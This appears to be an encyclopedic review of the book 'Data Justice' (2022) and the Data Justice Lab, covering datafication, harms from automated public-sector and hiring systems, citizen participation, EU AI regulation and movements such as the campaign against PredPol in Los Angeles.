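# "Data Justice" (2022) by Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré

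## The book, its authors and what they mean by data justice

*Data Justice* (2022) is a short scholarly book by Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré, who direct the Data Justice Lab, a research group that began at Cardiff University in 2017. It examines what happens to fairness and power as governments and companies turn more of social life into data. The authors treat this change as a question of social justice and think public debate, which usually focuses on privacy, efficiency or biased algorithms, is too narrow.

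SAGE published the book in September 2022. According to the Lab's website, *Exploring social justice in the age of datafication*, it opened a series on data justice that the Lab edits. The argument is brief, since the bibliography starts on page 139 of 173 numbered pages. The authors wrote the introduction together and then took two chapters each. Some listings, including one by the International Association for Media and Communication Research, wrongly describe the four as "editors", although nobody else contributed a chapter.

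| Chapter | Author |
|---|---|
| 1. Data and capitalism | Lina Dencik |
| 2. Data and governance | Joanna Redden |
| 3. Data and de-westernization | Emiliano Treré |
| 4. Data harms | Joanna Redden |
| 5. Data and citizenship | Arne Hintz |
| 6. Data and policy | Arne Hintz |
| 7. Data and movements | Emiliano Treré |
| 8. Data and social justice | Lina Dencik |

*Datafication* is the concept that connects the chapters. Calvo (2023), in *Data justice*, a Spanish-language review of the book, reports that it means turning behaviour and social relations into data that people can analyse for various ends. On page 2 the authors describe it as an assemblage, a working combination of innovations, infrastructures, discourses and practices. If a local council scores families for the risk of child neglect, the innovation is the scoring model, the infrastructure is the linked databases and the supplier's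 servers, the discourse is the promise of earlier help at lower cost, and the practice is what social workers do when a score is high. A researcher who looks only at the model will ask whether it predicts well, but the other three parts could do damage even if it predicted perfectly. Calvo credits the assemblage view with keeping the authors from a purely technological account.

### From the Snowden leaks to a research group

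The idea of data justice is older than the book, and for these authors it began with surveillance. In June 2013 the press began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, which showed how the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, gathered ordinary people's communications data in bulk. Opponents responded mostly with software and law. They promoted encrypted email, the Tor browser and the messaging app Signal, and held "crypto-parties" to teach people to use such tools. Privacy International, Liberty and other groups lobbied over new surveillance legislation and took GCHQ to a tribunal, which found some of the agency's activities unlawful.

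Dencik, Hintz and Cable, in *Towards data justice* (2016), asked whether any of this had reached activists whose main cause was something else. They held 11 interviews of about an hour each in the UK between March and June 2015, with people from Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Campaign Against Arms Trade, the Muslim Council of Wales, the housing group ACORN and similar bodies. They left out digital rights groups and anyone who looked after an organisation's technology.

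These activists already knew about surveillance. Many had found undercover police in their own groups or knew someone who had, and only the scale of the leaks surprised them. Only Greenpeace had overhauled its communications as a direct result. Most of the others did not routinely encrypt anything. Some said they lacked the skill or the time. Others felt that secrecy was at odds with being an open, lawful mass movement; the interviewee from the Stop the War Coalition said they had "nothing to hide". The activists also depended on platforms that exposed them to monitoring. An organiser from the People's Assembly Against Austerity described a tool that sent out Facebook invitations 500 at a time, until five or six thousand people had one. Several interviewees were careful about what they posted. The activists sympathised with the digital rights groups but left campaigning against surveillance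 to them, which the researchers describe as "out-sourced".

Dencik, Hintz and Cable laid much of the blame on how specialists had framed the issue. Encryption training puts the burden on individual users, and lobbying on data protection takes place among experts, so neither gives a tenants' organiser much reason to join in. Drawing on work by Seda Gürses and colleagues, they added that campaigners against mass surveillance tend to accept "targeted" surveillance as the harmless alternative, although its typical targets are minorities and political activists. Campaigners may also come to see technology companies as protectors once those companies offer encryption. The deeper objection is that agencies and firms use bulk data to sort people into groups and predict what those groups will do. This sorting can deny someone an opportunity even if nobody has pried into their private life.

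The three researchers therefore adopted the term "data justice" for the ways data-driven processes affect people's claims to social and economic justice. They wanted activists on welfare, work, discrimination or the environment to treat data as one of their own concerns. They noted that an American consumer organisation founded in 2015 already used the phrase as its name. Their interviews are too thin to support this ambition. They interviewed eleven people, found mostly through existing contacts, which is enough to show that a split between "tech" and "social justice" activism existed, but hardly enough to show how common it was. The article's larger claim, that data systems help decide the outcome of struggles over work or welfare, rests on theory. The Lab has since tried to supply evidence for it in much of its work, including its studies of scoring in public services.

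Dencik, Hintz and Redden launched the Data Justice Lab in March 2017 with a public event in Cardiff. In the university's announcement, *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017), Dencik warned that profiling could cause whole communities to lose access to services or be wrongly targeted. Treré later joined as the fourth co-director. In their *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice* (2019), the four gave another reason for the Lab's existence. Discussion of digital technology had focused heavily on the United States, and they wanted to know what was happening in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America.

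That special issue of *Information, Communication & Society* came out of a conference the Lab held in May 2018. More than 200 people attended, including lawyers, geographers, computer scientists, philosophers and civil society groups. The eight articles approach data justice in different ways. Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas interviewed European human rights organisations and found that they often "see through" technology to older forms of discrimination. Gangadharan and Niklas conclude that research on data justice should make technology less central. Anna Lauren Hoffmann draws a related warning from US anti-discrimination law, which tends to treat bias as isolated incidents, each involving a single trait. Hoffmann expects engineers who repair algorithms on the same model to leave the sources of advantage unaddressed.

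Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das came closest to showing how the assemblage works in practice. They studied what happened when India built Aadhaar, its biometric population database, into its food subsidy scheme. Officials presented the change as a way to make anti-poverty programmes more effective. Interviews with recipients pointed to new legal, informational and design-related injustices, linked to a shift from subsidised goods towards cash. Dorothy Kidd, by contrast, described the weaker party using data. Indigenous groups have drawn their own maps since the 1970s to contest the extraction of resources from their land. The maps were most effective where they served long-term political organising.

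Dencik and colleagues doubted that anyone could achieve data justice. Data is so central to present-day capitalism, they wrote, that the phrase may look like an oxymoron, and adopting it as a goal might lend respectability to structures that ought to be removed. They preferred to use the term as a form of critique, but granted that others keep it as an ideal because an ideal helps reformers say what should change.

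### The argument of the introduction

Redden's *Data justice* (2025), an open-access chapter written for criminologists, gives an overview that she describes as a condensed version of the book's introduction. She starts from the position that technology is neither inevitable nor neutral. People design and buy data systems within a particular economy and for purposes that others may reject, so each system is a "site of struggle", a phrase she takes from Virginia Eubanks, who studies automated welfare. One of her examples is the Los Angeles police, who announced in April 2020 that they would stop using PredPol, a program for predicting crime. The department cited its finances during the pandemic, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had investigated and fought the system, credited years of organising. Either explanation supports her point that technology is not inevitable, though it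 is harder to tell how much the campaign contributed.

Data systems can also deepen existing inequality. Redden traces this to a long history in which states used maps, censuses and official categories to regulate people and to divide the deserving from the undeserving. Those categories carry over into software. A policing or child welfare system may give heavy weight to a person's postal code or receipt of benefits, which stand in for ethnicity or poverty even when neither is a variable. High scores then bring more official attention to the groups that already had most of it. Her evidence includes a ProPublica investigation that compared risk scores for 7,000 people in the United States with the charges they later faced. Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to be wrongly marked as future criminals.

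Redden writes that the spread of data collection "can and is" entrenching injustice. Her cases show that it can, but showing that datafication in general does so would also require examining systems that left inequality unchanged or reduced it, which a collection of harmful cases leaves out.

Dencik, Hintz, Redden and Treré leave the meaning of data justice open. Redden describes it as a developing research agenda with no "predefined end goal" and no set of practices that would suit every place. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) give a philosophical reason for this openness in *Data justice*, an essay published some months before the book. They borrow from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser the idea that a dispute about justice needs some agreement on what people may claim, who may claim it and by what procedure. Datafication unsettles all three. A complaint about data might concern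 who owns it, what someone infers from it or why anyone collected it; the people affected may live far from those who decide; and it is unclear whether courts, governments or engineers should settle the dispute. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero also argue that datafication brings its own justifications by spreading a view of how social problems should be understood and solved, an idea that returns in the book's closing chapter on social justice.

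An agenda of this sort helps a researcher decide where to look, but it offers much less guidance to an official who must approve or reject a system. Two other accounts from 2017 differ from the Lab's on this point.

In *What is data justice* (2017), Linnet Taylor defines data justice as fairness in how people become visible, and in how others represent and treat them, as a result of the digital data they produce. Taylor's framework has three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Justice in Practice* that visibility covers access to representation and privacy, engagement covers a share in the benefits of data and autonomy in technology choices, and non-discrimination covers the ability to challenge bias and the prevention of discrimination.

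Richard Heeks's *A Structural Model and Manifesto for Data Justice for International Development* (2017) concerns "structural data justice", the degree to which a society has the institutions, relations and knowledge that people need if data is to serve a good life. It revises an earlier model of structural data justice using field studies in India and Kenya. In the 2019 special issue, Heeks and Satyarupa Shekhar applied a similar framework to four projects that mapped poor urban settlements. They found that residents benefited, but outside organisations and wealthier communities benefited more, so relative inequality grew.

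The Lab's authors are closer to Heeks, who shares their interest in structure, than to Taylor. Taylor's pillars are conditions that a law could try to meet. The danger, from the perspective of the 2019 introduction, is that a government might meet them without changing the distribution of power. The disagreement is easy to overstate, though, because Redden cites both frameworks with approval and all of these writers started out dissatisfied with a debate about privacy and security.

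### The authors and the Lab today

Several of the Data Justice Lab's directors have left Cardiff, and the Lab now describes itself as a virtual hub spread across Cardiff, Goldsmiths in London, the University of Western Ontario in Canada and the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. Dencik works at Goldsmiths. Treré is at Santiago, where he leads a €1 million project on environmental activism and data. Hintz is still in Cardiff as a Reader, a senior academic rank, and the Lab still holds its conferences there. The 2021 conference was about public participation, and the 2023 conference was about collective experience. Around 200 scholars attended the fourth, in June 2026, to discuss how data-driven technologies have changed the state, according to the university's report, *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026).

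Dencik has since become more definite about what data justice should mean. In *'Rescuing' data justice?* (2025), she argues that policymakers, companies and much of civil society in Europe have translated it into individual rights, ethics codes and market solutions. She wants to recover a collective version by drawing on a socialist tradition that treats justice as critique and a feminist tradition that treats it as empowerment.

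## How companies and governments cause harm through data

The book's account of harm covers technology companies first, then the governments that buy or copy their systems, and finally the people whose data both hold.

### Companies that others depend on

In chapter 1, Dencik argues that technology companies use monopoly positions to accumulate data and extract value from it. Other institutions come to rely on systems these companies own, which she calls "infrastructural dependency" (p. 19, quoted in Calvo).

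A public body can become dependent on a supplier without planning to. It buys a system, moves its records there and lets go of the staff who used to do the work. By then leaving is expensive, and the supplier may treat the system's workings as a trade secret. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes how thousands of people lost food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or other benefits when Indiana automated its welfare decisions. The system did not work as promised, but the contract still bound the state, and Indiana and its supplier, IBM, fought a long and expensive court battle. Leaving was less expensive for Los Angeles County, which piloted a risk score for child welfare and dropped it because staff could not see how each variable affected a family's result.

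### Automated hiring

None of the eight chapters is about labour, which is surprising in a book that begins with capitalism. Work does come up in the introduction. In her condensed version of the introduction, Redden lists "working practices" among the things datafication is changing, and her first example of harm is automated hiring.

The Lab's main evidence on hiring comes from *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019), which examines three products used in the UK whose makers claim to reduce discrimination. Pymetrics, an American product, has applicants play games, infers their cognitive and emotional traits, and compares these with those of the employer's best performers. HireVue, also American, scores video interviews on what applicants say and how they say it, including the pitch of their voice. Applied, which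 is British, leaves the judging to people. It hides applicants' identities, suggests that several reviewers score each answer separately, and charts how each demographic group fares at every stage.

Pymetrics and HireVue both test for bias with the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the least successful group must pass at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful. If half of the male applicants pass, at least 40% of the female applicants must pass too. When a HireVue model breaks the rule, the company removes the features responsible and retrains it. One of its patents proposes to build the rule into the training. Instead of minimising a single overall error, the model would minimise

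E = E_A + E_B + E_C + … + P

Here E_A, E_B and so on are the model's errors for each protected group, scaled so that a large group does not outweigh a small one. P is a penalty, which is zero if the model satisfies the four-fifths rule and a value the user chooses otherwise.

Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues doubt that such methods solve the problem. The models learn from people the company has already hired, so they can reproduce its old preferences. If the data leave out rejected applicants, nobody can count the good candidates the model would wrongly reject. Pymetrics tests gender and ethnicity separately, so a bias against Hispanic women in particular could go unnoticed, and the published tests leave out class and disability. The patent includes no validation results. The four-fifths rule also does not come from British law, which sets no fixed ratio and lets an employer defend a disadvantage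 as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, a judgement that seems hard to program.

The three researchers' larger concern is the power that automated hiring gives employers. Employers learn more about applicants, who cannot negotiate and may never find out why they were rejected. A product could satisfy the four-fifths rule without changing any of this. Under data protection law as it stood in 2019, the researchers thought an applicant might do better to object to a fully automated decision than to try to prove bias. But the objection might fail if a manager had approved the result, even without reviewing it.

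Redden cites this study to support her statement that hiring systems "have been found to discriminate". The support is weak because the researchers worked from patents, company documents and some open-source code, and did not test any hiring outcomes themselves. They do summarise other people's findings, for example that Facebook did not show some job advertisements to older workers. Their own research shows how hard it is for an outsider to check a company's claim to have removed bias. They also note that discrimination against ethnic minorities seeking work in Britain has barely changed since the 1960s, so human recruiters are a low standard against which to compare these systems.

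### Governments that automate

In Chapter 2, Redden describes a "neoliberal governance" (p. 33) that leaves citizens to protect themselves against tracking and data extraction while the state automates decisions about them. Neoliberalism here means the belief that markets and personal responsibility should replace much of what the state does. According to Calvo, Redden traces the biased and dehumanising effects of automated decisions to "symbolic violence", a sociological term for the harm done by labels that make a low social position look natural.

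Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which Redden describes in Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do*, shows a state passing its own work to individuals. In 2016 the Department of Human Services began looking for overpaid benefits by averaging people's income over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and so to have been overpaid. Officials had previously investigated each suspected overpayment. Now the department sent letters automatically, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with pay slips from seven years earlier. The number of notices reportedly rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. One social service organisation found that a quarter of the notices it investigated were wrong. A court ruled the scheme unlawful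 in 2019, and the government settled a class action for $1.2 billion the following year.

The Lab ran a one-year project called "Data Scores as Governance" to find out how common scoring had become in Britain, and reported on it in November 2018. The UK had no public list of such systems, so the researchers sent 423 freedom of information requests, wrote a tool that searched government and news websites for relevant documents, and interviewed public officials and civil society groups. They identified 53 councils that used predictive analytics. The true number was probably higher, because some public bodies refused to give details, saying that these were commercially sensitive or that people might game the system.

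Privacy International's *Data scoring in UK councils lacks consistency or oversight* summarises the project's six case studies of councils. The councils followed no common standard and differed widely in how much they disclosed. Some built their own systems, while others bought from Experian, Xantura, Callcredit or Capita. Experian and Callcredit became known for credit scoring, which is consistent with the Lab's worry that commercial methods of ranking customers have spread to public services. In *The 'golden view'* (2019), Dencik, Redden, Hintz and Warne call the practice "citizen scoring" and report that the people involved often held polarised views of it.

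### Types of harm

In chapter 4, Redden sets out a taxonomy of "data harms", starting on or near page 60. According to Calvo, who does not list the types, Redden stresses that the practices behind these harms are a normal part of politics today and affect minorities most. In a video about the book, quoted in Rights for Children's *Data dangers*, Redden describes data use that "exploits, discriminates, invades privacy, surveils, injures, manipulates and excludes". That wording may follow the chapter's list.

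The types and cases below come from the *Data Harm Record*, not from the book. Redden, Jessica Brand and Vanesa Terzieva compiled this running list of reported cases for the Lab. Redden's *Six ways (and counting) that big data systems are harming society* condenses the list under six headings.

| Type of harm | A case from the Record |
|---|---|
| Targeting based on vulnerability | Data brokers sold lists of rape victims and the addresses of domestic violence shelters |
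| Misuse of personal information | American Express marked a man down in 2008 because other customers of the shops he used had repaid poorly |
| Discrimination | Minority neighbourhoods in the US paid more for car insurance than white neighbourhoods with the same risk |
| Data breaches | In 2015 hackers exposed user details from Ashley Madison, a website for extramarital affairs |
| Political manipulation and social harm | Oxford researchers documented attempts to sway opinion through social media in nine countries |
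| Data and system errors | Faulty automation in Indiana, Florida and Texas cut people off from Medicaid and food stamps |

Several of these cases support Redden's point about normality. The brokers were selling their lists as a product, and American Express was using its data as it intended. The evidence for manipulation is weaker, since attempts to sway opinion may fail. The headings also mix causes of harm, such as breaches and errors, with effects, such as discrimination. Robo-debt could go under errors or under the targeting of vulnerable people.

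The six headings don't include separate ones for physical injury or exclusion, both of which Redden mentions in the video. An Arkansas case comes close to being an example of both. Nurses there decided how many hours of home care a severely disabled person needed, until the state started using an algorithm instead. Seven people sued, six of whom had lost more than 30% of their weekly hours, according to Scientific American. In May 2018, a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm, and held the agency in contempt when it refused. The agency stopped using it later that year.

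### A risk score for families in Hackney

The arguments of all three chapters apply to a system that the London borough of Hackney tried out. *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020) compares it with systems in Bristol and Manchester.

Hackney council began using the Early Help Profiling System in 2015 to find children at risk of abuse or neglect. Xantura supplied the system, working with the consultancy EY, and London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, helped fund it. The system combined records of school attendance and attainment, health, housing and family finances. It kept families under pseudonyms until their predicted risk crossed a threshold, then identified them and compiled a report for a social worker. Each month the council received a list of up to 20 families. The system's developers stressed that social workers still made the decisions.

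Redden, Dencik and Warne give financial reasons for the council's interest. Funding for children's services in England had fallen by 20% in real terms over ten years. Under the Troubled Families Programme, which the government launched after the 2011 riots, councils could earn funds by identifying families with several problems, such as crime, truancy or unemployment, which required them to link records from different agencies. The programme therefore rewarded councils for collecting data about individual families, and the researchers argue that it drew attention away from the causes of poverty.

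Families had little chance to protect themselves. Hackney published a general privacy notice but did not notify families individually or let them opt out. The council said disclosure might undermine its interventions and damage the supplier's commercial interests. Manchester, by contrast, usually asked for consent.

The most likely victims were families the system flagged by mistake. Serious abuse is rare, so even a fairly accurate model will produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 families are abusive, a model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest will still flag 495 innocent families, and about six in seven alerts will be false. The three researchers cite an investigation of a real model in Los Angeles that did worse, flagging people falsely 96% of the time. A family may remain under suspicion, and earlier research shows that scores influence professionals even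 when they know the scores are unreliable.

It is not known whether any of this happened in Hackney. Press reports in 2018 credited the alerts with early support for 400 families, but the council had no baseline to show how many of them social workers would have found anyway. No one measured the harm to wrongly flagged families either. Hackney dropped the system in 2019, saying the data were more limited than expected and too variable in quality to justify further spending. Tower Hamlets also cancelled a trial of a similar Xantura system, while Thurrock was still running one in early 2020.

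Hackney fits chapter 2 very well and chapter 1 only in part. Commercial secrecy kept the public from learning how the score worked, but the council was not locked in and left after a disappointing pilot. Bristol avoided the problem by building its own system because it wanted "complete control over everything". For chapter 4, Hackney is an example of risk rather than documented harm.

### Why agencies cancelled systems

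Hackney's system is one of 61 automated decision systems covered in *Automating Public Services*, which the Lab and the charity Carnegie UK published in September 2022, the same month as the book. Redden and colleagues did most of the research in 2020. They asked experts for examples of systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, searched news and official documents for more, and then studied 12 cases closely, using 23 interviews. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, 10 in the UK, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half were in policing and law. Agencies stopped 31 systems after putting them into use. Another 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition.

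Most cancellations had more than one cause, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
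| Procurement or ownership | 6 |

Governments were more than twice as likely to act on doubts about whether a system worked as on their own concerns about privacy or fairness. In Illinois, for example, the child welfare agency used a program that gave 369 young children a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury" within two years, but the program failed to predict two deaths that caused a public scandal. The agency let the contract lapse in 2017.

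The objection that a data system violates people's rights and the objection that it doesn't work can reinforce each other. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud by linking data on people's work, property, income and debts. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods wanted to know why the government had singled them out, and a coalition of rights groups and a trade union went to court. In February 2020, judges in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The minister decided not to appeal, because the system had not been effective.

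Procurement or ownership was the deciding issue in only six cancellations. This is weak evidence against Dencik's argument about dependency, because an agency that depends heavily on a supplier will struggle to cancel, so a study of cancelled systems probably leaves out the worst cases.

### What collected cases can establish

The Data Harm Record and the study of cancelled systems prove that data systems harm people, and the best-documented cases also show how, but they cannot show how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many systems are in use and how many decisions each one affects, and most of the governments in the study publish no register. The recorded cases could overstate or understate the harm. Journalists and campaigners tend to find the most dramatic failures, but people who do not know they have a score cannot complain about it. Plum Consulting's *Review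 of literature relevant to data protection harms* (2022) found that nobody seemed to have studied the likelihood of some harms systematically. One probable reason is that an injury may occur months or years after the event that caused it.

The cases also provide little evidence on whether people would have decided better. Redden and colleagues concede that human assessment "is not without its own bias" and prefer it partly because people can discuss their reasons. Robo-debt is stronger evidence than most, because the number of notices rose sharply after the department removed a human check. Arkansas also replaced human judgement, but the seven people who sued were presumably among those who had lost most, so we can infer little from their cuts about the average recipient.

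Redden and colleagues recommend that agencies show a system is safe and effective before they use it, as health and safety law requires for other products. This recommendation does not depend on knowing how common harm is. They point to What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre that built and tested its own predictive models for child welfare and found no evidence that the models worked well.

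## Citizens, law, social movements and knowledge beyond the West

The other five chapters deal with how people can respond to data systems. Hintz writes about citizens and the law, Treré about social movements and ideas from outside the West, and Dencik about what a just outcome would involve.

### The citizen-consumer

In chapter 5, Hintz argues that datafication weakens democracy by producing a "citizen-consumer" (p. 87), who has many digital services to choose from but little say in their design. A parent might book a doctor, pay council tax and apply for a school place online, yet have no way to stop the council from running the same records through a risk model.

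Hintz had already worked out much of this argument with Dencik and Karin Wahl-Jorgensen in *Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* (2019). In the 1990s and early 2000s, many people hoped that the internet would produce more active citizens. The book describes two developments that disappointed this hope. States began to filter and block online speech, and states and companies began to monitor people through the traces they leave online. Joachim Åström explains in *Book Review* that monitoring shifts agency from citizens to whoever processes their data. What others infer from people's records now matters as well as what people do. Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen therefore speak of "datafied" citizenship instead of "digital" citizenship, a change that Gangneux (2019), in *Digital citizenship in a datafied society*, considers one of the book's important lessons.

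"Data Justice" draws on its authors' research in Britain after the Snowden leaks. They studied policy documents and news coverage, and interviewed parliamentarians, security experts, journalists, activists and members of the public. They found that policymakers largely left the individual citizen's perspective out of their framing of the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which kept the state's surveillance powers and extended some of them. Mainstream news coverage helped make surveillance seem normal, and the public stayed fairly quiet. Rather than put this down to apathy, Dencik and her colleagues think many people had come to see surveillance as inevitable, an attitude they call "surveillance realism", and had to get by within systems that now reach into every part of life.

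Many of the usual remedies treat people as consumers. Transparency, like encryption, leaves the burden on individuals, who have to keep up with processes that are hard to understand. Gangneux adds that companies can use a consumer-driven approach to avoid regulation. "Data Justice" calls for "a more collective form of resistance" (p. 139), but Gangneux would have liked the book to explain what a data justice framework entails and how it could connect users, academics and activists.

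Åström objects that the Snowden leaks are too narrow a basis for a general account of citizenship. Much government profiling has nothing to do with security, and public bodies may automate simply because they must do more with less money. The Lab's later study of Hackney supports this objection, since cuts to children's services gave the council a financial motive. Åström also cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which Americans' views of algorithmic decisions depended heavily on what was being decided and who was affected. The account also lacks a baseline. Few benefit claimants helped design the paper forms and means tests that came before the software, so it is hard to tell how much influence datafication has taken from them.

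### Collective control of data

Chapter 6 is about policy. According to Calvo, Hintz argues that legislation shares this individualism and does not provide for people to manage data together. The American Express customer in the Data Harm Record shows why that matters, because control over his own data would not have protected him from a judgement based on other shoppers' debts. Hintz also wants citizens to be able to dispute the premise that collecting data is necessary and justified.

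In *Advancing civic participation in algorithmic decision-making* (2021), a Data Justice Lab guidebook for public officials, Harry Warne, Dencik and Hintz suggest ways to involve citizens. They wrote it with input from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI. Several of the methods use a "mini-public", a group of ordinary people selected at random to reflect the wider population.

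| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 people hear from experts, then decide or advise | Two five-day juries in 2019 weighed the accuracy of AI decisions against how well people could explain them |
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 250 people deliberate, for anything from a weekend to several months | 60 people discussed facial recognition and other biometric technologies in 2020 |
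| Permanent mini-public | Randomly selected residents work alongside elected politicians | Madrid set up a group of 49 in 2019, which did not long survive a change of city government |
| Community oversight | Police disclose their surveillance technology, and the city council decides on its use with advice from residents | At least 15 US jurisdictions had adopted a model law from the American Civil Liberties Union |
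| Participatory budgeting | Residents propose projects and vote on which to fund | Paris announced €500 million for 2014 to 2020 |
| Public ownership | A city takes control of data back from companies | Barcelona has pursued "technological sovereignty" since 2016 |

Warne and his co-authors recommend judging such exercises by Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", which rises from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. They warn that those that give people no power may discredit participation itself. Their examples on AI are mostly around the middle of the ladder. The 2019 juries informed official advice from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, but did not decide anything. The local health service did accept a Forest of Dean jury's choice among three sites for a hospital, but that decision was not about AI.

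Participatory budgeting comes closest to addressing Hintz's question about whether data collection is necessary. The guidebook suggests that the public could compare the suppliers, costs and purpose of a proposed data system, and that one of the options should use no technology. Hackney's residents could then have weighed a profiling system against more social workers. The guidebook gives no example of a government that has tried this.

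### What EU law has changed

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, does more for individuals than for groups. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation if an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects them. But Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, so a campaign group can complain in its own name.

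Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, but they do not have to consult anyone. Under Recital 96 in the Act's preamble, they "could involve" representatives of those groups "where appropriate". This would be consultation at best, although *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that national authorities are free to demand more.

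The European Union has also delayed the duty to carry out these assessments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is August 2030. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were, so it is unclear how useful the right will be until those rules apply.

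The 2026 regulation also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This may well make some systems fairer, but it treats discrimination as a reason to use more data, while Hintz wants people to be able to ask whether anyone should have collected the data at all. The EU does prohibit some uses outright. A new ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026.

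### The campaign against predictive policing in Los Angeles

In chapter 7, Treré extends data justice from technology activists to the much wider base of social movements. Calvo reports that, in Treré's view, movements do more with technology than use it to protest. Many of their supporters regard data justice as a precondition for social justice in general. This is more hopeful than the 2016 study, whose interviewees left campaigning about surveillance to specialists.

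The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, one of Redden's examples, fits Treré's description well. It is a community alliance based in Skid Row, a poor district of Los Angeles. According to CalArts' *Fall WHAP! Series 'Black Out'*, it formed in response to a police order that let officers gather intelligence on non-criminal behaviour.

The coalition opposed two programs. Police used Operation LASER to map crime hot spots, send officers to them, and identify people they thought likely to commit violent crimes. PredPol, which the department had used since 2011, predicted crime in plots of 500 by 500 feet. In an account published by Black Agenda Report, the coalition says it began studying the link between data-driven policing and land while investigating whether "hot spots" had played a part in the police killing of a Skid Row resident. It also says its organising secured the country's first public hearings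 on data-driven policing.

LASER ended first. Police Magazine's *LAPD to Dump Program that Uses Data to ID Likely Offenders* (2019) reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, was giving in to criticism from privacy groups and from an audit by the department's inspector general. Redden notes that the audit found problems including weak oversight, inconsistency and racial profiling. At a public meeting, residents complained that the department was not scrapping its programs completely. Courthouse News reported that Hamid Khan, a coordinator of the coalition, told the meeting that the police had a habit of dropping controversial programs and bringing them back later.

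In October 2019 the coalition organised a letter in which 450 academics rejected the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm. Khan later wrote to the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, to demand that it dismantle PredPol and hold public hearings. On 15 April 2020 Moore ended the use of PredPol.

The reason for cancelling PredPol is disputed. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, the department gave a financial reason, saying that the city had frozen new contracts. Khan replied that the decision was "clearly the community rising up". A third possible reason is that the department doubted PredPol worked, since internal audits had suggested it was struggling to measure the system's effect on crime. That would fit the Lab's finding that such doubts are the most common reason agencies cancel systems.

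These explanations are compatible. The freeze explains the timing, but a department short of money still has to choose what to cut, and by 2020 PredPol had little proof of success and hundreds of academic critics. The end of LASER is better evidence of the campaign's influence, because it came a year before the pandemic and followed public criticism. However, the audit makes it hard to tell how much the campaign achieved by itself.

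The police continued to rely on data. In July 2020 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) wrote to the commission about a new program called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which it described as a plan to use the department's whole "Architecture of Surveillance". The coalition is not a neutral judge of the program, but events unfolded much as Khan had predicted.

### Against data universalism

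In *Big Data from the South(s)*, Milan and Treré (2019) use "South" for any place where people suffer discrimination or resist injustice, which would include Skid Row, even though it is in one of the richest countries in the world. They write the word in the plural because such places have little else in common. Their paper is the best available guide to chapter 3, in which Treré rejects *data universalism*, the assumption that datafication works and is experienced in the same way everywhere.

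The idea builds on work by Anita Say Chan, who studied attempts to bring Peru online. Chan found that people far from the centres of the technology industry did much more than copy Silicon Valley's vision of the future. Milan and Treré think research on datafication is similarly wrong to take wealthy liberal democracies as its model. The Dutch campaigners who defeated SyRI, for instance, could turn to an independent court. Someone who generalised from that case might recommend litigation in a country where judges never rule against the government.

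Milan and Treré also want researchers to pay less attention to data and more to people. Their model is Jesús Martín-Barbero, a Spanish-Colombian philosopher who shifted the study of media in Latin America from media institutions to what people did with media in homes, bars and squares. They hope similar research on data will uncover ways of thinking about data that surveillance realism has made hard to imagine.

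In Argentina, for example, activists connected with the feminist movement #NiUnaMenos ("not one woman less") created a national index of sexist violence in 2016. In *#NiUnaMenos*, Chenou and Cepeda-Másmela (2019) draw on press coverage, social media posts and interviews to describe the project as data collection "from below". Governments have long used statistical indexes, and here a protest movement adapted the tool to its own needs.

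This kind of borrowing is central to chapter 3. Calvo writes that, for Treré, decolonising knowledge means both pointing out the historical dominance of Western views and recognising that knowledge comes from mixing and encounter. If so, it makes little sense to look for a pure Southern alternative to Western data science. Milan and Treré likewise warn against romanticising the South or Indigenous knowledge, and against reversing old prejudices by treating everything modern as bad and everything traditional as good. They accept that practices in the North and South are often the same, and say that researchers should investigate differences instead of assuming them.

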